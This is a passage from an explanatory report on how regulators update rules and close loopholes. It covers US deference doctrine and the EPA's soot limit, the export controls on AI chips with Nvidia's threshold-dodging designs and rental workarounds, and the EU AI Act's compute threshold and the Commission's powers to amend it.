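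Environmental groups saw the bubble as a way around a permit system that Congress had designed for places with dirty air, while the EPA and industry saw it as a sensible way to modernise plants. The bubble was a loophole created by the EPA itself if Congress meant every large new boiler to have strict controls, but it was what lawmakers intended if they cared only about a plant's total emissions.

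### Chevron

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the rule and won in the appeals court. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1984, in a case named after the oil company Chevron, which had joined in to defend the bubble. The justices found no sign that Congress had considered the question, and set out two steps for such cases:

1. If Congress has directly addressed the question, the court and the agency must follow what Congress said.
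2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court must accept the agency's reading as long as it is permissible, even if the judges would have preferred another.

The court reasoned that agencies know more about their subjects than judges do and answer to an elected president, while judges do not answer to voters.

For 40 years, an agency could close or open a gap by reinterpreting an unclear word, without waiting for Congress. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker studied appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 and found that agencies won 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and 39% when judges decided the meaning for themselves. The doctrine may not explain the whole difference, because judges who already agreed with an agency may have been more willing to apply it.

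Deference also allowed an agency to change its interpretation of a statute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified broadband as a lightly regulated "information service", reclassified it in 2015 as a "telecommunications service" subject to stricter rules, and later restored the original classification. Courts upheld the classification each time, although Congress had not amended the statute.

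### Loper Bright step by step

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* began with herring boats. A federal agency wanted some of them to pay for the observers they carried to collect data on the catch, at up to $710 a day. The statute did not say whether the agency could charge boats in that fishery. In June 2024 the Supreme Court used the case to overrule *Chevron*, mainly because the Administrative Procedure Act instructs courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". Judges now proceed roughly as follows:

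1. They work out the best reading of the statute and do not treat an unclear word as permission for the agency to choose.
2. They may give weight to the agency's view, especially if it rests on expert knowledge or if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has held it consistently since.
3. They ask whether the best reading itself gives the agency discretion. A statute may do so by letting the agency define a term, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".
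4. If so, they decide how far that discretion extends and check that the agency used it rationally.

Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* still stand, including the one on the bubble.

Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, listed questions that she thought scientists should answer, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under drug law. She saw many of these ambiguities as policy choices that Congress would rather leave to specialists. The majority saw them as legal questions with a best answer, and replied that agencies have no special skill in resolving legal ambiguity and that judges can still consider expert evidence.

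In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears most challenges to national air-quality limits, applied the new method to the limit on soot. In 2024, under President Biden, the EPA cut the limit for fine particles to 9 micrograms, less than four years after keeping it at 12 under President Trump. It relied on a supplement to its earlier scientific assessment instead of doing a full new review. Several states and industry groups sued. After Trump returned to office, the EPA took their side and asked the court to cancel the rule. Vargas (2026) points out in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* that this would have let the agency avoid the public procedure for repealing a rule.

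The Act requires a "thorough review" of the standards every five years. The next sentence, which omits the word "thorough", says that the Administrator "may review and revise" them earlier or more often. The EPA now argued that every revision needed a thorough review. The judges decided this question themselves and rejected the EPA's reading, partly because it would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science. But the Act leaves the choice of the number to the "judgment of the Administrator", so they gave the agency's evaluation of the data "an extreme degree of deference" and left the limit of 9 in place.

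The ruling lets whoever runs the EPA update standards more quickly. The law firm Bracewell (2026) observed that the agency can now reopen standards it dislikes with less analysis. The agency would still need scientific reasons to raise a limit.

A new soot limit does not reduce pollution by itself. The EPA had two years to name the areas that exceeded the limit but did not. *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules* (Silva, 2026) reports that a court found in July 2026 that the agency had broken the law, and that it now has until early 2027 to name them. That will be more than five years after it reopened the standard, and states will then have to write their plans to meet the limit. The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to review the soot ruling.

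### What kind of drafting courts now reward

Lawmakers who want an agency to deal with future workarounds now have to say so in the statute. The dispute over the bubble policy shows how much that wording matters.

| Wording of the statute | Who decides whether a plant is one source |
|---|---|
| "Source", with no definition | The court |
| "Source, as the Administrator defines it by regulation" | The EPA, within limits that the court sets |
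| The same, plus "and may redefine it to prevent avoidance of the permit requirement" | The EPA, which can also answer a new workaround if it can show that the change prevents avoidance |

The stablecoin law's power to prevent evasion is a grant of the third kind. This technique has a weakness, because drafters must guess which terms will need flexible definitions. Loopholes often depend on a term they did not anticipate, and the agency can no longer rely on ambiguity in that term.

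Courts may also find an express grant of power too vague to support a very large regulatory step. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in 2022 to the EPA's plan for power stations, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a federal licensing system for advanced AI would therefore need new legislation.

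Rulings since 2024 have followed the wording of statutes fairly closely. The law on overtime pay exempts professional and managerial staff and lets the Secretary of Labor "define and delimit" those categories. In September 2024 an appeals court relied on that grant to uphold a minimum salary for the exemption. Two months later, a Texas judge struck down a large increase in the minimum because it would in effect have replaced the statute's test of job duties. The FCC had no such grant for broadband, and an appeals court rejected its reading of the law after it reclassified the service again in 2024.

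The ruling in a Detroit ozone case was similarly split. According to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Upholds EPA's Exceptional Events Determination*, the judges accepted the EPA's technical finding that exceptional events had distorted some pollution readings. But they overturned its decision to take the area off the list of places that exceed the limit, because the area had not met the Act's other requirements. These individual cases don't establish a success rate. Agencies may also have stopped trying some interpretations of the law that they would have defended under *Chevron*, and those never reach a court.

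### How much power can Congress hand over?

Congress may not give away its power to legislate. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate authority to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it has not struck down a federal law for lacking one since the 1930s. In 2001 the court ruled that the instruction to the EPA to set air-quality limits that protect public health with a margin of safety met this test.

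Opponents of delegation tried again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural health care. Congress set no maximum, and the FCC adjusts the rate every quarter using forecasts from a private non-profit company. The challengers argued that this let unelected people set a tax.

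The court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. The law told the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for the purpose, which the majority read as setting a maximum as well as a minimum. The law also described whom and what the fund could support. The private company only advised the FCC, which made the decisions. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the dissenters, thought a power to raise money needed a numerical limit or something similar.

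Under *Loper Bright*, courts respect a statute's express grant of discretion to an agency, and *Consumers' Research* makes such grants safer from constitutional challenge. Lawmakers can let an agency choose and update a number if they state what it is for.

### Who can dismiss the experts?

In 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal without good cause. President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners in 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court ruled for the president by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision.

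The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters, and the majority thought the president could not be responsible for officials he could not remove. The opinion quotes a warning by Alexander Hamilton, one of the framers, that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

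The dissenters answered that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887 and that the Constitution does not mention removal. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be different. The court upheld its governors' protection from removal on the same day, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

Dozens of other commissions have similar protections that are now in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress could still require a quorum or votes from both parties before a commission acts, but this would slow the commission and might prevent it from acting at all.

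The ruling changes little at the EPA, whose Administrator has always served at the president's pleasure. Members of its advisory committee had no strong protection from dismissal either. In 2020 the committee could not agree whether to lower the soot limit. Biden's Administrator dismissed its members in 2021 and appointed a new group, which agreed unanimously that the limit of 12 should be lowered. Trump's EPA dismissed the members again in January 2025. New studies had appeared between the two reviews, so the change in membership may not explain the different advice, but neither side can easily rule it out.

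McCray and his co-authors found that all five adaptive programmes they studied separated the people who assess evidence from those who change rules. That arrangement may be easier to protect than an independent regulator. The *Slaughter* ruling concerns officials who exercise executive power and leaves open whether Congress can shield a body that only investigates and recommends.

### The European limits

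The European Union restricts delegation to agencies more tightly than the United States does. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. An Italian company, Meroni, refused to pay. The Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, which a court could check against objective criteria. The High Authority could not delegate wide discretion, because that would transfer responsibility for policy.

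The United Kingdom relied on *Meroni* to challenge a 2012 law on short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back more cheaply. The law let the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, ban the practice in an emergency. In January 2014 the Court upheld the law. The agency could act only if there was a threat to markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies, and its bans lapsed after three months unless it renewed them.

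The judgment relaxed *Meroni* somewhat, since deciding what threatens financial stability takes discretion. But EU lawmakers probably could not give an agency a power as open as the EPA's. The Parliament and the Council set the EU's limits for fine particles by directive. Their 2008 directive set an annual limit of 25 micrograms, which they did not replace until 2024, with a limit of 10 that applies from 2030. The EPA lowered its annual limit twice between the two directives. The new directive requires the Commission to review the scientific evidence by the end of 2030 and every five years after that, but in most cases lawmakers would still have to adopt a new limit.

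### What expert bodies do well and badly

Legislatures delegate to agencies because the agencies know more, but that same gap in knowledge makes it hard for legislatures to tell when an agency has stopped pursuing the goals it was given (Caputo, 2025, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*).

The soot standard is good evidence for the value of expert knowledge, because legislators would probably not have worked out for themselves that they should regulate particles by size. The gains may also be very large. McCray and his co-authors cite government estimates that clean-air rules supplied about three-quarters of the benefits of all major federal regulation, and another estimate that reducing fine particles and other particulate matter accounted for 90% of those benefits. These figures are very uncertain because they depend on how analysts value a longer life.

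Expert bodies are faster than legislatures but can still be slow. Congress last overhauled the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA has revised its particle limits four times since then. The 2024 revision took 33 months from announcement to final rule. Mark and Scher think that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI, where developers release new models every few months.

Continuity is harder to show, because the EPA took three positions on one soot limit in five years, each matching the party in the White House. The text of the Act and the court's insistence on scientific reasons did more than the agency to preserve the limit.

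The main argument against expert bodies is capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because each firm has much more at stake than each voter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, tested for leniency by comparing federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same American banks. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers attributed the gap to state officials' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. They found no support for the popular explanation that supervisors wanted jobs at the banks.

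A more direct example is the Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the agency's managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Aviation safety is also one of McCray's five adaptive programmes, because an independent board investigates every accident. These investigations are much better at preventing repeat crashes than at preventing the first crash from a given cause.

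Regulators often cannot hire enough people who understand the product, so they rely on companies. About a third of the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, left between 1998 and 2000, when Wall Street and even the bank regulators paid much more. Congress responded in 2002 by letting the agency pay more than the usual civil-service scale. The human nutrition programme in McCray's survey used to review its standards about every five years. After its core funding ended in 1995, it had to find sponsors for each review.

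The EPA now has the same problem. In July 2025 it said its workforce had fallen from about 16,000 to 12,400 since January, and that it would close its research office, which had written the scientific assessments for the air-quality reviews. It planned to move some of the work to a new office. A court can set a deadline for the overdue reviews, but the agency will need enough scientists to write them.

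## American export controls on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that controls exports of sensitive technology, can change its limits on AI chips overnight because, unlike the EPA, it does not have to consult the public first. It has changed them repeatedly since 2022. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has responded by making new chips that fall within the limits, and Chinese companies have found ways to use the restricted chips without importing them.

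### What BIS controls and why

BIS lists products by their technical characteristics and decides which countries and companies need a licence to receive them. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that need a licence for products others can buy freely. The strictest chip rules apply to Macau and to more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

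These controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States, including when a company resells it from one foreign country to another. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so BIS can regulate an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia.

Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of these chips at once. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) argues that such models could help a hostile government to develop weapons, spy, disrupt computer networks and spread disinformation. Companies also use the same chips to recommend videos and answer customers' questions, so a control based on the hardware affects a lot of harmless business.

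### The 2022 limits and the chips built beneath them

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for any chip sent to China that had a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. BIS included connection speed because chips that train a model together must constantly share results, and slow links leave them idle.

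A chip needed a licence under the rule only if it reached both a processing-performance threshold and a data-transfer threshold. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 on performance and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the transfer threshold. About a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it added the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the transfer rate cut from 900 to 400. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the performance threshold, but it did not need a licence because its transfer rate was below the limit.

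Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's clear test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. That is a fair defence of the chip's legality, but BIS wanted to stop China from training advanced models, and the H800 did not prevent that. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Because the links were slow, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, which left fewer for computation.

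### Total processing performance and performance density

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary of the October 2023 revision, notes that BIS presented it as closing loopholes and that the press expected updates at least once a year. The new limits, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November. BIS dropped the test for connection speed and used two measures of the chip itself:

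total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because this counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers. If a chip can handle several sizes, the highest result counts. The area includes only the parts of the chip made with advanced manufacturing processes.

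The A800 performs 156 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, and dividing that by its area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of 6.0. BIS set the following limits on data-centre chips exported to China.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
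| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Get a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which could then require a licence |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which could then require a licence |
| Anything lower | | Nothing |

The A800's TPP alone put it over the limit. The density limit is meant to stop designers from splitting a chip into smaller ones to get under the TPP limit. Without it, a designer could have cut the A800 into three chips with a TPP of 1,664 each, well under 4,800, and sold customers three times as many. Each of those chips would still have a density of 6.0, so each needs a licence. Cutting the A800 into four gives each chip a TPP of 1,248, which avoids both limits, but the buyer then has to connect four times as many chips.

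Within weeks there were reports of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. It performs 74 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, just below 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below 3.2. A chip with this TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2) to stay under that density. Nvidia therefore had to use a very large piece of silicon for modest performance, as the density rule was designed to require.

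BIS had set no limit on how fast a chip could read its own memory. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, against 3,350 for the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China. Memory speed matters when people use a finished model, because the chip has to reread the model for each piece of text it produces. A 70-gigabyte model could produce at most about 57 pieces of text a second for one user on an H20 and 48 on an H100. The H100 is still much better for training and for serving many users at once, when processing speed matters more.

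The limits were also looser for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. These chips needed a licence only if their TPP was 4,800 or more. Nvidia reduced the TPP of a gaming card to about 4,700 and sold it in China as the RTX 4090 D.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could still use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia's H20 stayed on sale for more than a year. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

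The government reversed its position in July and said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for a 25% fee. The same day, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

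The rule that followed in January 2026 kept the licence requirement but told officials to judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. This change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's, and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second. BIS also requires an outside laboratory to test each shipment and limits China to half the volume sold to American customers. Buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users.

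The government refused China a chip with a TPP of 2,368 in April and offered it one with a TPP of 15,800 in December. The reversal came while the two governments were negotiating over trade, after China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. No technical discovery about the chips explains the change.

### Foreign subsidiaries

The October 2022 limits applied to chips going to China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy them. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for any buyer that is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the buyer is located.

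In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It also moved the existing requirement for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system, and some exporters wondered whether the relocated requirement still applied.

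An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on 29 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On Sunday 31 May, BIS published guidance saying that the requirement had applied continuously since 2023. Officials then disagreed over whether the administration had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

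Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) gives BIS some support. It describes the May 2025 announcement as suspending the *new* requirements in the diffusion rule, and the headquarters test was older than that rule. But a company reading the regulations in 2025 would have found the test only in text that the diffusion rule had put there. If BIS is right, those sales broke the law and the sellers may face penalties; otherwise, the sales were lawful avoidance. Tech Times says the uncertainty lasted 18 months, but the dates it gives are just over 12 months apart.

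BIS tried to close a related gap in the Entity List, which restricts only the companies it names, so a listed company could set up a new company under another name and buy through that. An interim final rule of 30 September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. A company 49% owned by them would still have escaped. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China paused some of its own export controls. The suspension was set to run until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025).

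### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. This was lawful because BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A provider in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that it was forbidden to send to China and sell Chinese customers time on them.

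Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. American officials also suspect it of passing on the chips themselves, which would be evasion. Renting out the capacity was regulatory arbitrage, because it gave the customers much the same computing power as buying the chips would have.

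There was a case for leaving the rental gap open. A provider can cut off a customer who rents chips, but nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. Renting also kept Chinese developers paying for American technology. But cutting off a developer's access does not take away the models it has already trained.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS will decide applications case by case.

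The US rule on remote access to GPUs treats computing power as significant above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, which each have a TPP of about 15,800. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so training it on 760 chips would have taken about five months.

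BIS regulates the chips according to their intended use. The rule does not treat remote access as an export, although some news reports, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), said that it does. The old advice on cloud computing therefore survives in a narrower form. If a data centre starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Centres that already did so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to let BIS control remote access directly, but the agency relied on its existing powers.

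BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips, because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries without rewriting the rule, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

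The last main change concerns the factories that make chips for other companies. In 2024 researchers found parts made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei. Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List, had apparently obtained them through another firm. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required manufacturers and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips. According to a rule from April 2026, the presumption could be overcome if BIS had approved the designer or the packaging company, or if the designer met set criteria (BIS (2026)).

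The November rule leaves fewer of these routes open to designers in countries that need a chip licence. Lee (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper *ETNews* that the rule sharply restricts the route through approved packagers, to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in other countries. South Korean manufacturers and packagers fear losing business from legitimate designers.

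The rule has gaps that customers could test:

- **Separate sites.** BIS adds up computing power across data centres only if they are linked, meaning that they share resources and work as one. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. That would be a poor way to train one model, but it would be adequate for running a finished model, because any site can answer a user's request.
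- **Recommendation systems.** BIS exempted the commercial systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. These systems can run on the same chips that train advanced models, so a provider would have to know what its customer was running.
- **Headquarters.** A Chinese founder could move the headquarters to another country. BIS requires exporters and data centres to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, which makes this harder to hide, but the licence requirement itself depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are based.

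### How long the replies took

Where nobody knows when companies first used a gap, the table counts from the date of the rule that left it open.

| Workaround | Opened | Reply | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, with slower links | November 2022 | New limits, 17 November 2023 | 12 |
| H800, with slower links | March 2023 | New limits, 17 November 2023 | 8 |
| H20, below both new limits | November 2023 | Licence letter, April 2025 | 17 |
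| Buying through a foreign subsidiary | October 2022 | Headquarters test, 17 November 2023 | 13 |
| Doubt about the headquarters test | May 2025 | Guidance, 31 May 2026 | 13 |
| Ordering from a factory through a foreign designer | January 2025 | Fewer exemptions, 19 November 2026 | 22 |
| Renting chips abroad | October 2022 | Remote-access rule, 19 November 2026 | 49 |

The agency needed no new legal procedure for the remote-access rule, so something else must explain the four years it took. BIS normally drafts chip rules and sends them to other departments for comment. This time BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had pressed for action on Megaspeed and chip exports for months and that Commerce had stood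 in the way.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, inferred from the announcement that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end".

The EPA has review deadlines that a court can enforce. BIS had broad discretion and a technical staff, but nothing required it to use them by a particular date. In 2023 the press expected annual updates, but BIS had no legal duty to issue them.

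### Acting first and consulting later

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and consider comments before issuing a rule. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the agency cited that law for the November rule. The Act also exempts export controls from ordinary court review, so companies have much less chance of overturning a chip rule than an air-quality limit. They can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency has gone beyond its powers altogether.

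Advance notice would let buyers stockpile. In August 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies expecting tighter limits had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery the following year. BIS has issued most of its major chip controls as interim final rules, including those of 2022, 2023, January 2025 and November 2026.

The burden falls on companies that learn about a rule when it already binds them, and those unsure of the rule often stop more business than it requires. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) covers a report that Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Yet BIS had exempted American-owned buyers in those countries and let shipments already on their way arrive by 21 December.

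The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, as AIAIAI.FYI reports, and says banks have put related loans on hold. That sum overstates the harm to innocent companies, because some of the business was presumably the renting that the government meant to stop, and providers may recover some of the rest when they get licences.

Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027, which leaves BIS 29 days to correct any mistakes they reveal before existing data centres need their licences. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comments to challenge the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The firm also objects that BIS makes "contestable" statements about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal. Those statements would worry a provider that had relied on the agency's 2009 advice.

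### Whether the controls work

Nvidia argues that the controls hurt American companies more than they hurt China. In May 2025 Huang called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He also argued that competition from American companies abroad helps hold back Chinese rivals, and that a ban gives those rivals a protected market. His argument has some support, since in 2025 Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20, a useful American chip, to help domestic manufacturers.

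But China has long tried to replace imported chips, and would probably have continued without the controls. A government that forbids a company to sell its best products should also expect the company's market share to fall, so we cannot tell from that figure alone whether China has less computing power.

Defenders of the controls point out that some Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia or pay smugglers, and so evidently do not regard domestic chips as adequate substitutes. They also cite Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's success with the H800, sometimes cited against the controls, is better evidence against the loose 2022 limits, because Nvidia could legally sell that chip until BIS revised the limits.

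Smuggling is the strongest evidence that enforcement has fallen short. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis now says that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. That is roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power.

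These estimates are uncertain because smugglers hide what they do, and they cover only the chips that got through. To judge the controls' effect, one would also need to know how many chips China would have bought without them. Before 2022, Chinese companies could buy as many as they could afford.

A stricter rule on renting may also make smuggled chips more valuable by removing a lawful alternative. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them on chips abroad. Training would then depend more on domestic, licensed and smuggled chips, and the companies could run finished models at many small foreign sites, each below the threshold.

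## The European Union's AI Act and its updating powers

The European Union's AI Act depends partly on how much computing a developer used to train a model, whereas American chip rules depend on how powerful a chip is. The Act gives the European Commission several ways to change the computing threshold or disregard it. Lawmakers added this approach late, after their original way of classifying AI had failed.

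### Sorting AI by its purpose

The Commission's draft of April 2021 classified each AI system by the purpose its provider intended. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It listed other systems as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, in areas including hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers of those systems had to manage risks, check the training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most other systems, such as spam filters, had few or no new duties.

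ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because the model behind it had no single purpose. Lawmakers could have called every such model high-risk, but that would have imposed the same duties on writing stories as on diagnosing patients. They could also have regulated only the finished products, but a small company that uses someone else's model to rank job applicants cannot inspect the data that model was trained on.

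EU lawmakers chose to regulate general-purpose AI models separately, in a new Chapter V, while still sorting finished products by purpose. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU, the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

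### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure this reliably in advance, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations (roughly, additions or multiplications) meets this test. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations.

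Article 52 sets out what happens next:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.
2. It may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk.
3. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model gets the extra duties.
4. The provider can ask for a reassessment with new reasons, but must wait at least six months.

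The provider can rebut this presumption but has to produce the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as the model's size, test results, ability to act autonomously and reach. The Commission presumes that reach is high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or has capabilities that meet the test for systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether to act, and it can designate the model as a result. This route matters most for dangerous models trained with too little compute to trigger the presumption.

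### What the Commission can change by itself

Article 51 lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act to keep up with the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because developers can reach the same ability with less computing. More efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, so more companies can pass the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional, which is a reason to raise it.

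Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within an area already listed and is at least as risky as the uses there. The Commission cannot add a whole new area. Under Article 7(3), it can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if this does not lower overall protection. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, however, writes that the article allows only additions.

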